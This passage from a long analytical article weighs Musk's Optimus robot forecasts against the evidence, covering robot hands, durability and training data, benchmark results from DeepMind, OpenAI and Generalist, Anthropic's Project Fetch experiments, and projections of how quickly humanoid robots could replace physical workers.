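Musk hedged some of these predictions. He said the dates he gave in April 2024 were guesses. In January 2025 he said Tesla's internal plan was to make 10,000 robots, and that it would probably miss that number but make several thousand. By March the target was 5,000, and Longport cites reports that he abandoned it mainly because of problems with the robots' hands. Hawkins, in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, thought it unlikely that Tesla had made even 5,000.

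The latest target is vague in a different way. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that Musk gave no number of robots, so it isn't clear what would count as "at scale". In October, Musk had told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. Both statements can be true if production speeds up only at the end of that year, or if Tesla keeps most of the robots.

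### What is still unsolved

In October 2026 Musk said Tesla has to fix its robot's hands, durability and AI before it can deliver robots to other companies. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, says every humanoid maker is struggling with the same three problems.

A robot's fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant rubbing and knocking. People manage this partly because skin heals, which a robot's covering cannot do. An Optimus engineer told investors that the custom gears were not yet reliable enough either. The robot's value also depends on its hands, because most of the jobs Musk has in mind require them.

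Durability matters mostly because it affects the robot's monthly cost. Musk said that Tesla had to make sure the robot wouldn't wear out after a month of use. He also says that the cost of making Optimus is approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless two-seat car, which sells for $29,990 according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). A $30,000 robot that lasts three years costs about $830 a month before power and repairs, much less than a wage in a rich country. If it lasted only a month, almost nobody would buy it. A broken robot is also awkward to move. Musk told investors in July that a failed Optimus weighs 70 kilograms and has no wheels, so people have to carry it out "like a body".

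The AI problem is partly a shortage of data. Tesla's cars record their surroundings as customers drive them, but no fleet of robots does the same. So Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practice at what it calls the Optimus Academy. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, has described the training in stages. The AI model first learns from human data, including recordings of Tesla's factory workers and videos from the internet. A dedicated team then adds a small number of high-quality demonstrations. Finally, the robots try tasks themselves, in simulation and in reality, and Tesla uses their successes and failures to improve the model, a method known as reinforcement learning. Musk compared the robots to toddlers, who are wobbly at first and learn by playing, according to *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026).

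The scale could make a real difference, even though a model probably learns less from an hour of fumbling than from an hour of skilled demonstration. If 10,000 robots each practiced for 20 hours a day, they would produce 200,000 hours of experience daily, or 400 times the roughly 500 hours of recordings that Figure used to train one of its systems.

The plan is somewhat circular, though, because Tesla needs thousands of robots to finish the AI and has to build them before it has finished the hands. If the hands wear out quickly, practice will be expensive, and if the design changes, some of what the robots learned may not carry over. Because of the Academy, Tesla's first 10,000 or more robots also might do no useful work and earn no money from customers.

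Musk acknowledges that production may grow slowly. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts and almost no existing suppliers, and he said that output will move as fast as the slowest of the 10,000 things that have to go right. If each part independently had a 99.99% chance of being ready on time, there would be only about a 37% chance that all 10,000 were ready. At 99.9% each, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000.

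The schedule for 2027 leaves little room for such delays. Tesla's new AI5 chip, which should make the robots more capable, is due to enter production in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Musk said in October 2026 that Fremont would need at least a year to reach full speed. If "at scale" means full speed, the target of the fourth quarter of 2027 treats the earliest date he thought possible as the likely one.

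### Unreliable, or just late?

The table shows that Tesla met Musk's forecasts of a prototype in 2022 and a start to production by the end of 2026, but missed nearly all the others that have fallen due. The misses were substantial, since Musk had expected production in 2023 and useful factory work in 2024. Tesla was also late in every case, which supports a harsh reading of the forecasts, because if they were honest but uncertain estimates, some milestones should have arrived early.

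Musk's defenders can argue that he delivers, but late. When Tesla announced its robot in 2021, it had none to show, and a dancer in a bodysuit stood in for it. Five years later the company has a production line. His record with cars offers some support, since Tesla reached his target of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week about six months after his deadline of the end of 2017. Self-driving is a less encouraging precedent and probably a closer one, because it also depended on AI that didn't exist yet. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis in 2020. By July 2026 Tesla did have cars carrying passengers with no one supervising, and they had covered more than 380,000 miles, but an analyst on that month's earnings call put the fleet in the dozens. The defenders were right that Tesla would eventually run robotaxis, but anyone who had planned around Musk's date or number would have been badly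 wrong.

In April 2024 Musk predicted that Tesla would first sell robots to outside customers in about 20 months. In January 2025 he put those sales 17 to 23 months away, and in January 2026 about 23, so the predicted wait had not shortened in nearly two years. By October 2026 it had fallen to about 14 months, because Musk had kept the date at the end of 2027 instead of pushing it back again. That is the best evidence in the record that Tesla is catching up with its forecasts. But he kept the date partly by promising less. At Davos he spoke of sales to the public, and he now expects to begin with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, with homes to follow later.

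He has become more careful in other ways too. When asked when production would start, he said he needed to "inject some reality into the situation", Wayt reports in *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call*. His near-term forecasts now seem to reflect the experience of trying to build the robots, but his long-term ones have not changed in the same way. If the first robots aren't delivered until late 2027, two of the 10 to 20 years he allowed for work to become optional will have passed.

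### What Musk stands to gain

Musk has a large financial interest in people believing these forecasts. In January 2025 he predicted that Optimus could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue, according to Fortune (2025). In December 2026 he said that humanoids might provide about 80% of Tesla's revenue in the long run. Tesla's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 56% lower than a year earlier, and as the company earns less from cars, its share price depends more on products it doesn't sell yet.

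Musk's pay also depends on the robots. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a stock award that could be worth about $1 trillion if he earns all of it over ten years. Before the vote, he said he didn't want to build a "robot army" without a strong influence over it. The award has 12 parts, and he earns each one only if Tesla reaches both a market value target and an operating goal. Delivering a million robots is one of the 12 operating goals. Most of the others concern profit, and the rest concern cars, driving software and robotaxis, so he could earn most of the award without Tesla selling many robots. But enthusiasm about robots helps with every part, because it raises Tesla's market value.

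This gives Musk a reason to sound optimistic, though the robot goal itself depends on deliveries, not predictions. The goal of a million robots is also very modest compared with his public statements. Tesla could meet it with one year of production at Fremont's planned capacity, and it is a thousandth of the billion robots he expects within a decade.

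## Where the leaders disagree, and what the evidence on robots shows

Tesla is one of many companies building robots, and several others published test results in 2026. Those results show what robots can do now better than any of the leaders' forecasts do.

### Is the main obstacle the robot's intelligence or its body?

Altman and Hassabis think intelligence is the bigger obstacle. Amodei expects robots' bodies and their safety to take longer, and Musk says Tesla still has to fix both problems.

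Many of the new robots run on vision-language-action models. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, so it can recognize a watering can and interpret a request to move it. They then train it on recordings that pair what a robot's cameras saw with how the robot moved. When the robot is running, the model receives the latest images and the instruction and outputs numbers, such as target positions for the joints over the next moment. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

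Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, is a model of this kind. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but this one also controls the legs, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). In one demonstration, a humanoid called Apollo 2 heard a single instruction to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin.

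DeepMind's own tests gave mixed results. The success rates below come from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, except the one for precise insertion, which comes from eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
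| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
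| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The two light-bulb results are the most informative, because both used the same robot and hand. The hand can evidently grip and turn a bulb. eesel AI points out that unscrewing a bulb tolerates small errors, but screwing one in requires keeping it aligned while twisting. That suggests a control problem, as Altman and Hassabis would expect. But a person can feel the thread catch, so the model may also need better information from the fingers.

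The robots are also slow, and pause to work out moves that people make without thinking. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, said true dexterity was still a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Google has kept working on speed, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites its November announcement of a faster robotics model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

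*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested one of OpenAI's general-purpose models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and eight real robot set-ups. For most of the benchmarks, the model first studied recordings of successful attempts and wrote itself notes and programs. It also had up to ten times the usual number of steps. With these advantages, it succeeded 87.3% of the time on DexJoCo, a test of robot hands. On real robots, it was good at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Extra attempts helped less on real robots because they can damage themselves or their surroundings. The model also often couldn't tell whether an action had worked, and the scene could change while it was still working out what to do.

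The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, doubts that more training of the usual kind will fix this. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticized Tesla and Figure for planning to teach humanoids mainly with videos of people. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that kept the important information. Nobody has worked out how to record and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and video captures nothing they sense.

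Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The videos support a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws, because the numbness slowed her down but didn't stop her from lighting the match. But unlike a model trained on video, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of experience with touch.

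The best evidence against Brooks's view comes from the company Generalist, which released a robot model, GEN-1, in April 2026. Generalist first trained it on half a million hours of data from devices that people wore while doing ordinary activities, and then on about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 averaged 99% success on several simple tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for models without the first stage of training. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models.

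So robots can learn some delicate handling from recordings of people, but this doesn't fully answer Brooks. One of GEN-1's tasks was folding T-shirts, which Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had already listed as a job that needs no sense of touch in the fingers. Packing a phone into a case is stronger evidence against Brooks. Generalist also accepts part of his criticism, since it says the movements in remote-control recordings are slow partly because the operator can't feel forces. It says GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task. A later version, GEN-1.5, averaged 59% on ten tasks after seeing each one done once, IoT Tech News reports.

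Even a 99% success rate may be too low for some jobs. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds folds 300 an hour, so about three an hour would go wrong, and someone would have to deal with them.

None of these tests measured how long the hands last. GEN-1's published runs lasted hours, but a factory needs a machine that works for months or years. Brooks says no one has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry, which is why most robot hands are still two parallel jaws. Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along with humanoids as Tesla, though they haven't solved these problems either.

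Amodei's concern about safety also has some support. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot because it could fall on them. DeepMind's planning model can stop a robot when someone comes too close, but a robot that keeps stopping wouldn't be much use in a busy kitchen.

Patel's point about remote control suggests a fairly simple experiment that could largely settle whether the AI or the robot's body is the bigger obstacle. A skilled person would remotely operate a robot on tasks that a model has tried with the same robot, such as screwing in a bulb. If the person succeeded 95% of the time and the model 36%, the AI would account for most of the model's failures. If the person also failed half the time, the hand or its lack of a sense of touch would be a large part of the problem. For now, limited intelligence looks like the main obstacle to robots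 doing a new task at all, and their bodies may be the main obstacle to doing it all day for years.

### Will better AI speed up robotics?

Amodei expects powerful AI to transform the design and control of robots within a year or two. Altman and Hassabis also expect progress in AI to enable advances in robotics. Musk, however, has warned that production will move only as fast as the slowest of 10,000 parts.

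Anthropic tested a small part of Amodei's claim in August 2025. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. The organizers randomly assigned them to two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball on its own, but the Claude team came close.

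Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude rejected the easiest way to connect because of bad information, and the organizers eventually gave it a hint. That team was quicker at writing a program to steer the robot, but the Claude team's program was easier to use. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

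With only two teams, one unusually good programmer could account for much of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

The follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the programming tasks without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. The four tasks that both teams had completed in the first experiment took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181, and Opus 4.7 less than 10. Opus 4.1, the model from the first experiment, had got stuck on connecting to the robot when it worked alone. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics between the two experiments, which fits Amodei's view that general progress in AI carries over to robots.

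Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the robot's hardware was good enough for the task.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can quickly write software for a robot it has never used. They are much weaker evidence about building robots, because the robot dog was a finished product, so nobody had to design a motor or test when a part would break. The benefit of faster programming depends on how much of the work is programming. Suppose a new robot hand takes 24 months to develop, with 6 months spent on programming and 18 on making parts, assembling them and testing them until they wear out. If AI makes the programming 20 times faster, the project still takes 18.3 months. If AI also designs better hands, so that engineers need only half as many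 rounds of building and testing, the project takes 9.3 months.

Amodei's estimate therefore depends on AI reducing the number of physical tests, which Project Fetch did not measure. In a better experiment, two teams of engineers would each design and build a robot hand that survives a set number of hours of factory work, one team with the best AI and one without. This would be expensive and slow, but robot companies could publish similar evidence from their own records, such as how many prototypes each new hand required.

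### How long would it take to replace workers?

Musk expects a billion humanoid robots within a decade. Altman expects robots to multiply quickly once they can build one another, and Amodei expects them to spread very fast but not instantly. Hassabis has given dates only for the research breakthrough.

Experts disagree on when robots will be ready to start. Scientific American reports that in March 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the problem was a few years from being solved. Six months later Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

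If the robots do work, they could affect many jobs. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, roughly 60 million people work in groups of occupations that are mostly physical, such as construction, manufacturing, transport, repair, cleaning, food service and personal care in hospitals and homes. Adding nurses would raise the total by a few million.

If a robot works 5,400 hours a year, or about 15 hours a day, it works three times as long as a full-time employee. It would then replace one worker at a third of human speed and three at full human speed. The other assumptions are that a robot lasts five years and that every robot goes to the United States.

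If factories made one million robots a year, which is Tesla's planned capacity in Fremont, there would be five million in service after five years. The number would then stop growing, because each year's production would only replace the robots that wore out. Those five million would do the work of 5 to 15 million people, or 8% to 25% of the physical workforce, so robots would never replace half of it at that rate of production.

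If production instead started at one million robots a year and doubled annually, there would be 31 million robots after five years. Even at a third of human speed, they could do half of the country's physical work. At human speed, robots could reach that share one year sooner. So the growth rate of production matters much more than the speed of each robot.

The world is still far from a million robots a year. Counterpoint Research (2026) expects makers to ship just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 16,000 in 2025. If each one did the job of one full-time worker, they would replace fewer than one in every thousand American physical workers.

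If shipments doubled every year from 50,000, they would pass one million in 2031. Under the same assumptions, robots could do half of US physical work between 2033 and 2035, and it would take until 2040 to reach Musk's billion robots. Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, and they would have to keep tripling every year until 2035 to put a billion robots in service within a decade. Factories would then make nearly a billion robots in 2035 alone, around ten times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year.

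Market researchers expect much slower growth. Omdia forecasts about 2.6 million humanoids a year by 2035, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). That is about a tenth of what annual doubling would produce. Five years of production at that rate would total 13 million robots worldwide. However, the forecast dates from January, before most of 2026's growth.

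American employers may also have trouble buying the robots. Chinese companies made 77.9% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC, cited in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a higher share, 97%, from another firm, SAG. The US government has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, The Next Web reports.

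It is also unclear how many of today's humanoids do useful work. By Counterpoint Research's count, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 19% were for service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. That would mean about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. SAG instead found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. The categories may explain part of the difference, since a robot that performs in a shopping mall could count as either entertainment or commercial. In the third quarter, shipments passed 16,000, and most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

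Some robots are in commercial use. The largest maker, AgiBot, has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and another Chinese company, Galbot, supplies robots to pharmacies. But a working robot doesn't necessarily replace anyone. Fortune (2026) describes a cleaning service in Beijing that sends a human cleaner along with a robot that can sort shoes, fold clothes and change garbage bags. One customer found the robot inefficient and too big for a small home.

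Shipments are therefore a poor measure of how close robots are to replacing workers. Better measures would be how many robots customers still use a year after delivery, how many hours those robots work, and how many people have to supervise them. If customers reordered in large numbers and needed fewer staff per robot, the doubling scenario would become much more plausible.
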